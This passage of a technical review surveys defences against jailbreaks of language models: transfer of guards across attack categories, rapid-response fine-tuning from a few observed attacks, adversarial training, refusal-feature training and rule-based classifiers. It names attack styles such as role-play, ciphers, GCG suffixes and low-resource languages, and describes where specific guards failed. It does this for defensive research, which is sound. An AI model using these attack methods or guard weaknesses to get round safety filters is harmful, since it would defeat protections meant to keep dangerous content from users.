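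All these tests used the same kind of attack, so they show that topics are nearly interchangeable when the attack stays the same. For this defence, collecting 50 more examples from a second topic would add little. The tests don't show whether examples from a second attack category would add more. The direction transferred to several other image attacks, including rotated, mirrored and encoded pictures, but the defence does not cover text-only jailbreaks.

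Text and image attacks may work through different mechanisms. Wei and colleagues found that harmful answers to image attacks often included safety warnings, and that the activations of answered harmful requests remained easy to tell apart from those of harmless ones. They conclude that the model detects the harm but fails to refuse. Ball and colleagues found that text attacks made requests appear less harmful in the activations of most models they tested. If both are right, image and text attacks can disrupt different steps leading to a refusal, and a defence that repairs one step may not help against attacks on the other.

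### Transfer between models

In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) studied whether a defence chosen for one model would protect another. Their defence is a single example of an attack followed by a refusal, which the operator places before the user's prompt. For each of 23 models, they tried 220 examples on 99 attacks and kept the one that worked best. They then tested the chosen examples on other models with 550 attacks, 50 from each of 11 harm topics.

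To decide which model's defence to borrow, Helm and colleagues gave all the models the same prompts and converted the answers into lists of numbers. Models with similar answers are close together in what the researchers call behavioural geometry. When judged by a program that looks for refusal phrases, borrowing from the closest model cut attack success by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 for a random model from the same provider. The difference was smaller when a language model was the judge, with cuts of 22.1 and 21.2 points.

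The 11 groups are harm topics, and choosing the one example took 99 attacks, so this result doesn't show that one example can cover 11 kinds of attack. The defence also made the models refuse far more harmless requests. On the models Helm and colleagues had chosen the examples for, the share of harmless prompts answered fell from 73% to 41%, as measured by the refusal-phrase judge. The increase in refusals of harmless prompts roughly matched the reduction in successful attacks, so much of the apparent transfer may be the models refusing more requests of any kind.

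In the study, topics with similar wording also tended to produce similar patterns of distance between models. The correlation was 0.649, which suggests that the topics are related but not identical.

### Building a transfer matrix

A developer can measure how similar attack categories are by fitting one defence to each category and testing every defence on all of them. Each defence should be fitted on the same number of attacks and the same ordinary data. The test attacks should be new and carry requests absent from training, or a defence could succeed by recognising the request. The developer should also set every defence to the same false positive rate, measured on harmless requests that include some in the same disguises as the attacks, such as plays and ciphers. Without those, a filter that blocks anything unusual would appear to transfer to every category.

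In the invented example below, the forbidden word is again "purple", and each cell is an attack success rate:

| Defence fitted on | Stage play | Radio interview | Cipher | False authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Stage play | 4% | 8% | 39% | 20% |
| Radio interview | 6% | 5% | 40% | 21% |
| Cipher | 57% | 49% | 2% | 29% |
| False authority | 18% | 15% | 38% | 3% |

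Comparisons should stay within a column, because the attacks differ in strength even without a defence. The defence fitted on plays lets through 20% of false-authority attacks and 8% of interviews, but the starting rates were 30% and 50%. A transfer score corrects for this. Let A_0j be the success rate of attack j with no defence, A_ij its rate against a defence fitted on category i, and A_jj its rate against a defence fitted on j itself. Then

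T_ij = (A_0j − A_ij) / (A_0j − A_jj)

A score of 1 means that examples of i protect against j as well as examples of j would, and a score of 0 means that they do not help at all. From plays to interviews, the score is (50 − 8)/(50 − 5), or 0.93:

| Defence fitted on | Stage play | Radio interview | Cipher | False authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage play | 1 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Radio interview | 0.96 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
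| Cipher | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.04 |
| False authority | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 1 |

If the four categories were interchangeable, every score would be close to 1. Plays and interviews can share a category, since examples of either protect almost fully against the other, but ciphers need their own examples. The average score between different categories is 0.36, which describes none of these relationships well.

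Protection can also transfer mostly in one direction. Examples of false authority give 75% of the possible protection against plays, but plays give only 37% of the possible protection against false authority. A developer who can collect only two categories, and who accepts a score of 0.75, should therefore choose false authority and ciphers. Reaching 0.9 everywhere takes three categories: ciphers, false authority, and either plays or interviews. Fitting one defence on several categories at once may give better or worse results than these separate scores suggest, so the developer should also test the final combination.

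Ball and colleagues' results for Vicuna 13B form a real matrix of this kind, with 13 types of attack. Each vector stopped all 20 test attacks of its own type, and the average transfer score between different types was 0.97. The lowest score was 0.65, where a vector from attacks that ask for an encyclopaedia article left 35% of one kind of role-play attack successful. In the other direction, the vector from that role-play stopped every encyclopaedia attack. The random vector would score 0.34 on the same scale, so a matrix needs a control row to show how many attacks any disturbance of the model would stop. With 20 attempts in each cell, a cell with no successful attacks is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

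A matrix can also look uniform because of the way researchers wrote the attacks. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect prompt injections, using one of six attack types at a time. Every probe ranked every injection above every clean input, for a perfect AUROC of 1 in all 36 cells. But all six types told the model to output a fixed text and ended with the same instruction, which a probe could have learned from any one type. The probes also differed in confidence, which AUROC does not measure. A probe trained on all six types had an average log-loss (a penalty for confident mistakes and hesitant correct answers) of about 0.03 to 0.04, compared with roughly 0.15 to 0.27 for probes trained on one type. A filter with a fixed threshold depends on those confidence levels, so perfect ranking does not guarantee that a threshold chosen for one attack type will work for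 another.

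## Fitting a defence from a handful of attacks

A developer who discovers a new jailbreak may have only one or two examples of it. If the other attacks in its category resemble those examples closely enough, the developer can try to stop the whole category. Peng and colleagues call this approach rapid response. Some attacks will still succeed, so the approach depends on finding them and refitting the defence before many people use them.

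### From one attack to a new guard

Suppose the forbidden word is still "purple", and one user has got past the guard model with a stage play. The guard missed the attack, so the developer first has to learn of it another way, such as from a red teamer, a user's report or a slower classifier that reads finished conversations. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after the user has received it, but not while the model is writing it.

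Next, a language model writes synthetic variants of the play. Given the play and a different forbidden question, it summarises how the attack works and writes a new play around the new question. Peng and colleagues spread 1,000 attempts per attack strategy across many harmful requests. If every play were about the same topic, the guard might learn to block that topic rather than the attack.

The developer then adds harmless prompts, including some harmless plays, so that the guard can't succeed by blocking every prompt or every play.

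Fine-tuning adjusts the guard's weights to separate the two groups. Peng and colleagues trained the guard for one pass through the data using LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged.

Fine-tuning also shifts the guard's scores, so the developer has to set a new threshold. If the old guard blocked 60 of 6,000 harmless prompts, the developer ranks the new guard's scores for those prompts and puts the threshold just below the 60th highest, so that the new guard also blocks 60. Any fall in attack success then can't come from blocking more of these prompts.

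The last step is to measure the false positive rate on harmless prompts that were not used to train the guard or set the threshold. A guard usually does better on prompts it has trained on, so reusing them would make the rate look too low.

### Six strategies and five methods

For each of their six attack strategies, Peng and colleagues also built an altered version that the defence never trained on:

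| Strategy | Altered version |
|---|---|
| A program rewrites the request until it works | Also misspells and translates words |
| The request is part of a coding or table-filling task | Uses a different kind of task |
| The prompt asks the model to relax its rules | Adds a second instruction |
| A long prompt shows many harmful answers | Shows more of them |
| A conversation moves gradually towards the request | Encodes the user's messages |
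| The request is in code | Uses a different code |

The experiments used Meta's Llama Guard 2 to protect three models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The training, test and altered attacks each used a separate set of 100 harmful requests.

The reductions in attack success of more than 240-fold and 15-fold are averages over the three models for one method, fine-tuning the guard on one observed attack per strategy. If an attack originally succeeded 40% of the time, these reductions would lower its success rate to about 0.2% and 2.6%, respectively.

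Fine-tuning was one of five methods that used the same observed attacks and synthetic variants:

| Method | How it works | Same strategies | Altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Retrains the guard | 99.6% reduction | 93.6% reduction |
| Regex | Blocks prompts that match text patterns written by a language model | More than 15-fold reduction | Much less effective |
| Embedding | Fits a linear classifier to a numerical summary of each prompt | Smaller reduction | Much less effective |
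| Guard few-shot | Shows the guard the five known attacks or variants most similar to the prompt | Smaller reduction | Holds up better than regex and embedding |
| Defence prompt | Adds a reminder of the model's principles to the user's prompt | Smaller reduction | Sometimes more effective |

All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests. Fine-tuning added the fewest refusals, and Peng and colleagues considered the increase acceptable for every method.

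Text patterns work well on attacks that repeat the same wording, but much less well when the wording changes. The few-shot guard is the easiest of the five to update, because the developer only has to add attacks to a list. But it can use just five examples at a time, while a fine-tuned guard learns from every example on the list.

Much of fine-tuning's advantage comes from synthetic variants, which cut the average attack success rate from 12% to about 1.3%. The researchers kept the training set the same size by repeating attacks when they had fewer variants, so the gain came from variety, not longer training.

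The other methods benefited less. Attack success roughly halved for regex and embedding, and hardly changed for the defence prompt. Without variants, however, the defence prompt did better than fine-tuning, so a developer who can't generate good variants may be better off with a method other than fine-tuning.

Attack success against the fine-tuned guard also fell by about 40% when Peng and colleagues used their strongest model instead of their weakest to write the variants, although results did not improve steadily from one model to the next. Even the 70-billion-parameter model they mainly used often failed to imitate an attack. One of its coded prompts decoded to a muddled question about "secure access" to a network. In another case, it turned a request for a weapon into a request for a device to warn the community in an emergency. If such prompts are labelled "jailbreak" in the training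 data, the guard learns to block the form of an attack regardless of its content.

### How much one example leaves out

The guard could already recognise harmful requests before it saw any of the six observed attacks, so rapid response only had to teach it to recognise disguised ones. The long-prompt attack never succeeded in its original form because the guard detected the harmful text inside it. Peng and colleagues had to modify the attack to get it past the guard.

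The variants also draw on what the language model that wrote them already knew. A model that understands ciphers can write hundreds of coded prompts after seeing one, because the example shows which of its many known techniques to use.

The altered versions were not entirely new either. One added misspelled and translated words to the program-written attack, but the task-based attack in the training data already used both tricks. Another encoded the messages in a gradual conversation, and coded requests were also one of the training strategies. Some of the 93.6% reduction may come from recognising these techniques in a new combination. Since all six strategies were in the training data, the figure does not measure how well the defence stops other categories of attack.

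The false positive result is also weaker than it looks. Peng and colleagues set the threshold on the training data, then measured refusals on WildChat, the public collection of conversations that also supplied the harmless training prompts. They acknowledge that fine-tuning probably adapted the guard to this collection. Ordinary conversations also contain few harmless requests in code or inside elaborate fictional scenes, so a guard that blocked everything in those forms would have scored almost as well on this test.

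### Later tests

Anthropic has since applied the method to attacks written by people. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the company's protections for models that might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's researchers split about 16,000 prompts from an earlier red-teaming exercise into two halves by date. They generated variants of the attacks in the first half, trained a classifier on them, and tested it on the second half. Attack success fell from 11% to 0.53%.

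A split by date is more realistic than a random one, because the developer has to stop attacks written later. But the later attacks may have come from the same red teamers using the same techniques, and Anthropic did not report results by category. The first half also contained about 8,000 prompts, so the test shows that synthetic variants work on human attacks, but not that a handful of examples is enough. The test is also not an independent replication, since two of the researchers behind Rapid Response worked at Anthropic.

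The Chinese company Sangfor Technologies uses a similar method with fewer observed attacks. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how the company updates its 1.7-billion-parameter guard model in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*. For each new threat, staff write a description and collect at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training items, half harmful and half harmless.

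For a new attack technique, these models work out rules for rewriting text in that style, then apply them to plain requests from ten harm topics. They also apply the rules to harmless requests, so the guard trains on examples of the style labelled harmful and examples labelled harmless. A separate step checks each label and sends faulty items back. The harmless examples and the label check address the main weaknesses in the data Peng and colleagues used.

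The harmless half turned out to matter as much as the attacks. The table compares the original guard with the version fitted to each threat:

| Threat | Guard | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | Original | 42.6% | 17.8% |
| Help with gambling | Fitted | 98.9% | 1.5% |
| Role-play attacks | Original | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| Role-play attacks | Fitted | 97.7% | 1.7% |

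Before fitting, the guard already caught nearly all role-play attacks, but only because it blocked two-thirds of the harmless requests in the same test. Fixing that required examples of harmless role-play rather than more attacks.

It did not need all 4,000 items, either. Ming and colleagues ran the existing guard eight times on each item and kept every item with at least one wrong answer or an uncertain result. They added a sample of the easy items, drawn more heavily from whichever label the guard already classified well. For role-play, the resulting 2,235 items gave an F1 score of 98.44 out of 100, compared with 98.46 for the full set. Keeping only the 1,674 difficult items lowered the score to 89.37.

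Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. Each round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. A threat generally counted as solved only if its F1 score was at least 95 and no earlier threat's score fell by more than five points.

These threats included new harm topics and new attack techniques, and learning to stop one often did little to help the guard stop the next. Its F1 score on requests disguised as mathematics rose only from 58 to 69 over five rounds of training on other threats, then reached 97 once it trained on that technique. The researchers also reproduced attacks from a published paper that used the same technique, and the guard's final score on those was 92. The gap is modest, but it supports collecting examples from more than one source.

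The system failed to solve only one threat, an attack written in a language with little training data. The models that write the variants are weak in such languages, and two rounds of training failed. This result and the failure with coded prompts in Rapid Response suggest that a few examples are enough only when a language model can imitate the attack well.

### Learning from two prompts

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, used no synthetic variants. They updated a small guard after each attack prompt and tested it on 50 other prompts of the same type. Across ten attack types, the guard needed between 2 and 38 updates to reach its best detection rate, with a median of 2. It learned fixed templates fastest and requests encoded in base64 or translated into Zulu slowest.

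Two examples would be remarkably few if the guard had not already trained on about 19,000 plain prompts, and on 17,176 jailbreaks that taught it to recognise unusual inputs.

More seriously, the updates and the tests of each attack type contained only attacks, so a guard that learned to block everything would have scored 100%. Yang and colleagues checked for damage on 954 plain prompts, of which 640 were harmful. If F1 treats harmful prompts as the positive class, as is usual, a guard that blocks all 954 scores 0.80. When the researchers updated all of the guard's weights, it detected every attack but scored 0.80 on the plain prompts, the same as blocking everything. The LoRA version scored only slightly better, at 0.85. Neither the attack tests nor the plain prompts included harmless requests in base64 or Zulu, so the median of two may partly measure how quickly a guard learns to reject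 an unfamiliar form.

### When only one topic is forbidden

Defences can fail even when they cover only one harm topic, where a developer might hope that a few examples would go further. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested defences that had only to stop a model from giving bomb-making instructions, and each one failed against at least one attack.

They judged answers by hand. If a benchmark uses an automated judge, a developer can get a perfect score by installing the same judge as the filter. For the guards, they asked how many harmless requests each would have to refuse in order to stop every successful attack. For example, if one harmful answer gets a score of only 0.2, the threshold must be no higher than 0.2, and the guard then also refuses every harmless request that scores above it. They considered a guard broken if this share exceeded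 5%. Four of the six guards they tested show how the weaknesses differed:

| Guard | Known attacks | Program-written attacks | Innocent framing | Instructions aimed at the guard | Automated search for a suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, short prompt | 0% | 5.8% | 21.7% | 37.9% | 38.3% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0% | 0.4% | 96.4% | 30.7% | 100% |
| Prompted GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 100% | Not tested |
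| The researchers' own guard | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The first three guards stopped all 321 known attacks without blocking harmless requests, but failed against other attacks. The prompted GPT-4o detected attacks whose innocent framing got them past the other guards, but attackers could exploit its ability to follow instructions.

Wang and colleagues built their own guard by refining a prompt for GPT-4o. People made more than 3,000 attempts to break it in a public challenge and found six attacks that worked, which the researchers used to improve the prompt. The improved guard withstood the new attacks in the table but consistently failed on one of the 321 known attacks. Because it had no adjustable threshold, that failure counts as 100%.

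Training the protected model had similar limits. Versions of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on 3,725 attacks resisted known and program-written attacks, which resembled the training data. The innocent framing still worked 10% to 60% of the time, although these figures come from only ten answers per version.

Forbidding one topic reduces the number of harmful answers a defence must recognise, but an attacker can still use every category of attack to ask for them. The test was also harder than most real attacks, because the attackers could read the guards' prompts and some of their internal probabilities. Newer defences for narrow domains, such as Cunningham and colleagues' production system, are much stronger, but that system did not learn from a handful of attacks.

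### What each example costs

Rapid response can begin only after an attack has succeeded and somebody has noticed. If a developer's monitoring catches a share q of successful attacks, an average of k/q attacks will have succeeded by the time it has collected k examples. When monitoring catches one success in ten, the model will have given an average of 10 harmful answers by the time the developer has one example, and 300 by the time it has 30. A method that needs one example therefore has an advantage over one that needs 30, even if both produce equally good guards.

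Developers can avoid much of this problem by getting examples elsewhere. Sangfor's staff also collect attacks from their own red-teaming, new research papers and security forums. Anthropic offered $1,500 to $26,000 for reports of jailbreaks that work across many questions about weapons. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a guard trained continuously on new attacks that a program keeps evolving, so training doesn't depend on users finding them.

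Attacks are difficult to detect automatically in live traffic because they are rare. The detector that Yang and colleagues built to flag unusual prompts caught 95.5% of attacks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were attacks. But attacks made up about half of the test set, which means the detector also flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts. On a service that receives a million harmless prompts and a thousand attacks a day, it would flag about 35,000 harmless prompts, and fewer than 3% of flagged prompts would be attacks.

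Some new threats don't look unusual. When Ming and colleagues ran this detector on two kinds of misinformation written in plain language, it flagged nothing, so the guard never learned to block them. Their own system looks for clusters of at least 30 conversations that differ in meaning from the training data, and a person decides whether each cluster is a threat.

Once a developer has the examples, training is a small part of the delay. Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to build a new classifier and one to two hours to evaluate it, but deploying it could take days. The company expects to fix many vulnerabilities within 1 to 10 days, but allows weeks or months for attacks that require a new kind of defence.

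Whether such delays are acceptable depends on how much an attacker can do in the meantime. Anthropic assumes that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon. It expects a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak to be available on at most one day in five to ten. Over a 60-day project, that would give an attacker up to 6 to 12 days of access. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker if a small amount of help is enough to make a weapon. Where a single answer could cause serious harm, Peng and colleagues advise against relying on rapid response alone.

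A case from June 2026 shows that even a minor bypass can have serious consequences. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers got Anthropic's new model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Less capable models could do the same, but the US government responded with export controls three days after the model's release, and Anthropic suspended access for all users. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and restored access on July 1. That figure covers only the reported technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier stops related ones.

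Anthropic has drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 for cybersecurity jailbreaks to help developers decide which reports need the fastest response. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easy it is to find.

Fitting a guard quickly also tends to make it block too much. The new classifier for Fable 5 flagged more harmless coding requests. In the earlier test on red-teaming data, the false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expected more examples of harmless advanced biology to lower that rate.

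Later experience with Fable 5 supports that expectation. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then specified the permitted uses in more detail, generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. The number of biology requests diverted to a less capable model fell by about 85%. The company says the classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it does not give attack success rates from before and after the change.

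Attackers can also influence the data a guard learns from. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that such poisoning can make a guard fitted by rapid response miss attacks or block harmless requests. Ming and colleagues have a person confirm each new threat before training begins, partly to make such poisoning harder.

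## More examples or more kinds of attack

A developer who has patched the latest jailbreak can spend the rest of the budget on collecting more examples of attacks the defence already covers, or on looking for new kinds of attack, which requires people or programs that can invent them. The developer could also train a larger model on the same examples, or choose a training method that needs no attack examples.

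Suppose a filter for the word "purple" misses 5% of attacks written as stage plays and 90% of attacks written in cipher. Training it on more plays might halve the 5%, while training it on a modest number of ciphers could remove most of the 90%. But training on ciphers may not help at all against new kinds of attack. A method that taught the filter to recognise a question about purple in any disguise would help against all of these attacks, if it worked.

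### Two hundred new attacks per round

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured the effect of adversarially training language models on a steady supply of new attacks. The models had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters and sorted texts into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. An attack therefore succeeded when it changed a correct label, rather than when it drew out a harmful answer, as with a chat model.

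The main attack, GCG, automatically searches for a short string of meaningless tokens that changes the model's output. At the strongest setting used in training, the search ran for 64 steps and tried 128 candidates at each step, so attacking one text could take about 8,000 runs of the model.

In each round, the researchers attacked 200 texts, using the classifier as it stood after the previous round, and added the results to a pool. They then trained the classifier on 1,000 texts, with up to 800 from the pool and the rest unaltered. They favoured recent attacks and those that were hardest for the classifier. They also made the search for attacks stronger from round to round, because a search of fixed strength soon stopped finding any that worked.

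On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, when the pool held 1,000 attacks. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually held steady or improved. The classifiers could not have got these results by treating every strange ending as suspicious, because the researchers attacked texts of both classes and kept the true labels. A filter that labelled every text with a strange ending as spam would have misclassified the ordinary emails the researchers had attacked.

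Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack, and a spam classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. During adversarial training, larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but used more computing power overall because each round required so much more. A developer who pays red teamers for every example therefore has a reason to train a larger model, while one who can generate attacks automatically and is short of computing power may do better with a smaller one.

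### How far the protection carried over

Howe and colleagues also tested the trained classifiers on attacks that differed from those in training:

| Difference between training and test | What happened |
|---|---|
| The same search runs for twice as many steps | Protection carried over at every size |
| A different, weaker search chooses the string | Protection carried over at every size |
| Training uses random strings, and the test uses GCG | Attack success on small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models gained less |
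| The string moves from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through | Larger models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
| The string moves to the beginning | No model was reliably protected |

Random strings were very easy to produce, but training on them was a poor substitute for training on strong attacks. Training on strong attacks protected against weak ones much better than training on weak attacks protected against strong ones.

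All of these tests used one category of attack, a meaningless string added to a text, yet moving the string to the beginning was enough to defeat the defence. Howe and colleagues ran that test with only one random seed because it was expensive, but other tasks gave similar results. Training on more attacks of the original kind had not taught the classifiers to ignore strings wherever they appeared. Training on several positions at once might have done so, but the researchers did not try it.

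### Why the attacker gains when both sides double their spending

Howe and colleagues estimated A, the computing power an attacker needs for a 2% success rate, and compared it with D, the computing power used for adversarial training. When both are plotted on logarithmic scales, the points for each model lie roughly on a straight line with slope s, so A grows roughly in proportion to D^s.

The slope was below 1 for every model size. If the slope were 0.5, doubling D would multiply A by 2^0.5, or about 1.4. An attacker who also doubled their resources would then have about 1.4 times what they needed for a 2% success rate, so more than 2% of their attacks would succeed. To hold the rate at 2%, the developer would have to quadruple D whenever the attacker doubled their resources. The slope was even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

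This compares how fast D and A grow, not how large they are. D is the computing power used once to protect every text, whereas A is the computing power needed to attack a single text. On the spam task, adversarial training that used 0.001% as much computing power as pretraining cut the success rate of an attack of fixed strength from 50% to under 10%.

For the same amount of defence compute, larger models also took more compute to attack. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it, but only at sizes beyond those that Howe and colleagues tested. The balance also depends on how the developer finds attacks to train on. GCG uses a lot of compute, and Howe and colleagues suggest that methods which work directly on the model's internal state could shift the balance towards the defender.

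### Simulating attacks inside the model

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, tried such a method on chat models. They averaged each model's activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. The resulting direction, called the refusal feature, strongly influences whether the model refuses.

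Four kinds of jailbreak, from automated suffixes to templates written by people, pushed the activations towards the harmless end of this direction. When the researchers reset the activations along this direction to their usual value for undisguised harmful requests, the attacks largely stopped working. This agrees with Ball and colleagues' finding that different attacks make the model represent a request as less harmful.

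A developer can therefore imitate a jailbreak without writing one. During training, Yu and colleagues removed the refusal feature from the model's activations on some harmful requests and trained the model to refuse them anyway. They left its activations on harmless requests unchanged and trained it to answer those normally. They recalculated the refusal feature every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because training kept changing the model.

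The table shows attack success rates averaged over the four kinds of jailbreak:

| Training | Attack prompts in training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 16.6% | 70.9% | 34.8% |
| Refusing plain harmful requests | None | 16.5% | 41.6% | 26.5% |
| Refusing attacks found by GCG | Many | 12.4% | 27.2% | Not completed |
| Refusing with the feature removed | None | 7.8% | 18.4% | 9.2% |

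The second and fourth rows used the same requests and refusals, so the improvement came from removing the feature. Without that step, training on thousands of plain requests had almost no effect on Llama. Removing the feature even worked better against GCG than training on GCG's own attacks, with GCG succeeding 13.3% of the time on Llama, compared with 22.5%. Training on GCG attacks also took about 1,700 times as many forward passes.

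The benefit was smaller for jailbreaks written by people. On Gemma, removing the feature left their success rate at 9.9%, the same as with plain refusal training. Llama and Gemma still answered about as many harmless requests that sound dangerous, but the share Mistral answered fell from 92.4% to 88.4%.

A method that uses no attack examples can still need variety in its ordinary data. Some GCG attacks still worked on Llama, often by getting the model to answer in Italian or in slang. The researchers had calculated the refusal feature from ordinary English instructions, and they suggest using requests in more languages and styles.

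*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) also trains a defence on simulated jailbreaks, but does not assume that they all shift the model's activations in one known direction. It starts from the activations of harmful requests that the model refuses and searches for directions that would lead the model to comply. It then trains a small component to push those states back towards refusal while leaving harmless requests largely unchanged. The two steps alternate, so the defence keeps training on new simulated attacks. Across three language models and six well-known families of jailbreak, attack success rates were mostly below 5%. As training went on, the simulations covered more of the internal changes that real jailbreaks cause, which may explain why the defence worked on attacks that were not in its training.

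### Starting from written rules

A developer can also start from a description of the harm. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues trained Anthropic's guard models from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, one rule permits explanations of household chemicals and another forbids help with acquiring restricted ones. A language model writes requests for every rule, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. When the policy changes, the developer edits the rules and generates new data.

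The method also uses attack examples. The researchers translated and paraphrased the data, put requests inside known jailbreaks, and had a language model write new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. But they started from the rules, so the guards trained on a broad range of harmful content as well as on attacks. They had earlier tried fine-tuning the protected model on successful attacks, and found that what it learned did not reliably carry over, for example from ordinary text to computer code.

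The test of the guards used 5,681 jailbreak attempts built from techniques and text changes that were absent from the augmented training data. The guarded model blocked more than 95% of these attempts, compared with 14% without guards. With the guards, refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more compute.

Human attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one jailbreak that would make an earlier prototype answer ten questions about weapons. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so this result does not show that a usable filter would have resisted the same attackers.

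### Changing number and variety separately

Larger collections of attacks are usually also more varied, so it is hard to tell which property helped. In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed size and variety separately. Their defence adjusts a language model's attention heads, the components that determine how tokens draw on one another, without changing the model's weights. Training selects a fifth of the heads and learns when to strengthen or weaken each one's output, by a factor of up to five.

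The researchers' smallest training set had 15 harmful prompts and 15 harmless ones. The harmful prompts were five plain requests, five human-written jailbreaks and five GCG attacks. To test variety, they took all 15 harmful prompts from one of these groups. To test quantity, they kept the mix and used up to four times as many prompts.

They tested the results on five language models with nine sets of harmful prompts. Six sets used attacks that were never in training. Five of those six were automated searches for strings, much like GCG. The exception was PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording a request in ordinary language. The table gives averages over the five models:

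| Harmful prompts in training | Success, all nine sets | Success, PAIR | Ordinary requests not answered | Harmless but alarming requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 28.8% | 51.1% | 0.9% | 8.6% |
| 15 plain requests | 3.6% | 6.2% | 1.5% | 10.3% |
| 15 jailbreaks written by people | 1.7% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 11.1% |
| 15 GCG attacks | 2.8% | 7.7% | 2.0% | 11.4% |
| 5 of each | 3.4% | 7.7% | 2.3% | 10.1% |
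| 20 of each | 0.9% | 2.1% | 3.2% | 13.0% |

Variety made almost no difference. Models trained only on plain requests rejected 96.44% of harmful prompts, and models trained on the mix of three groups rejected 96.58%, a difference of about 15 prompts out of 10,575. Models trained on fifteen jailbreaks written by people did better than those trained on the mix, and did best against PAIR, the attack those jailbreaks most resemble.

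The number of examples appeared to matter more than the number of kinds of attack. Doubling the mixed set reduced attack success from 3.4% to 1.3%, and a second doubling reduced it to 0.9%. But the models also refused more harmless requests, so some of the improvement may come from greater caution.

With so few examples, the results could also depend on which ones happened to be chosen. One model, DeepSeek, rejected 93% of new human-written jailbreaks after training on plain requests alone, but 73% after training on the mix, which included five human-written jailbreaks.

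The training method had a larger effect than the mix of attacks. With the same 30 prompts, another method that adjusts attention heads left an average attack success rate of 20.5%. Standard fine-tuning reduced it to 3.9%, but the resulting models answered only a quarter of ordinary requests.

The test was also fairly easy. Undefended models rejected about 71% of the harmful prompts, and on Llama 3.1 two of the string attacks succeeded less often than plain requests. None of the nine sets was built around ciphers or foreign languages, so the models could usually still read the harmful request.

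Attackers succeeded more often when they adapted to the defence. Obidov and colleagues reran GCG and PAIR directly against models defended with 15 plain requests, and the average success rate rose from 5.3% to 14.8%, compared with 40.8% for undefended models. They did not repeat this test with a more varied training set, so variety might still help against attackers who adapt.

Sharma and colleagues got a different result when they varied the quantity and variety of their guards' training data. They measured how many harmful items each guard caught at a fixed false positive rate. More training data substantially improved the results, and more transformations, such as translations, paraphrases and jailbreak techniques, generally did too. Every guard in the transformation test trained on a quarter of the full amount of data, so the improvement did not come from extra text. Guards built on larger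 models also did consistently better, and among guards that checked prompts, the larger ones had a smaller gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks.

The two studies probably differ because their attacks changed the request in different ways. Adding a string to a plain question leaves the question readable, and a chat model with safety training has already been trained to refuse it. Obidov and colleagues only had to strengthen that refusal, and plain requests were enough to do so. Translation and encoding change the request itself, and a guard that has not been trained on a particular encoding may not recognise the content. More varied examples should therefore help most when they present harmful requests in forms that the defence cannot yet recognise.

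How far more data helps also depends on the defence. Sharma and colleagues' fine-tuned guards kept improving with larger training sets, but Cunningham and colleagues' probe stopped improving after a quarter of the data. A probe has far fewer adjustable weights than a fine-tuned guard, so more examples may stop helping much sooner.

### When recognising the harm is enough

A developer can list the forbidden content but not every disguise that attackers might invent for it. A filter that recognises the answer "purple" works for plays, interviews and any other disguise that leaves the word visible. This is the main reason to expect a defence that learns the harm to transfer better than one that learns the form of an attack. Learning the harm also makes it easier to avoid blocking harmless plays, since the play format alone doesn't trigger the filter.

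The advantage depends on the defence being able to see the harm. In a simple model, let v be the share of attacks that leave the harm visible to the filter, and let c be the share of those that the filter catches. If it catches none of the others, then

attack success rate = 1 − v·c

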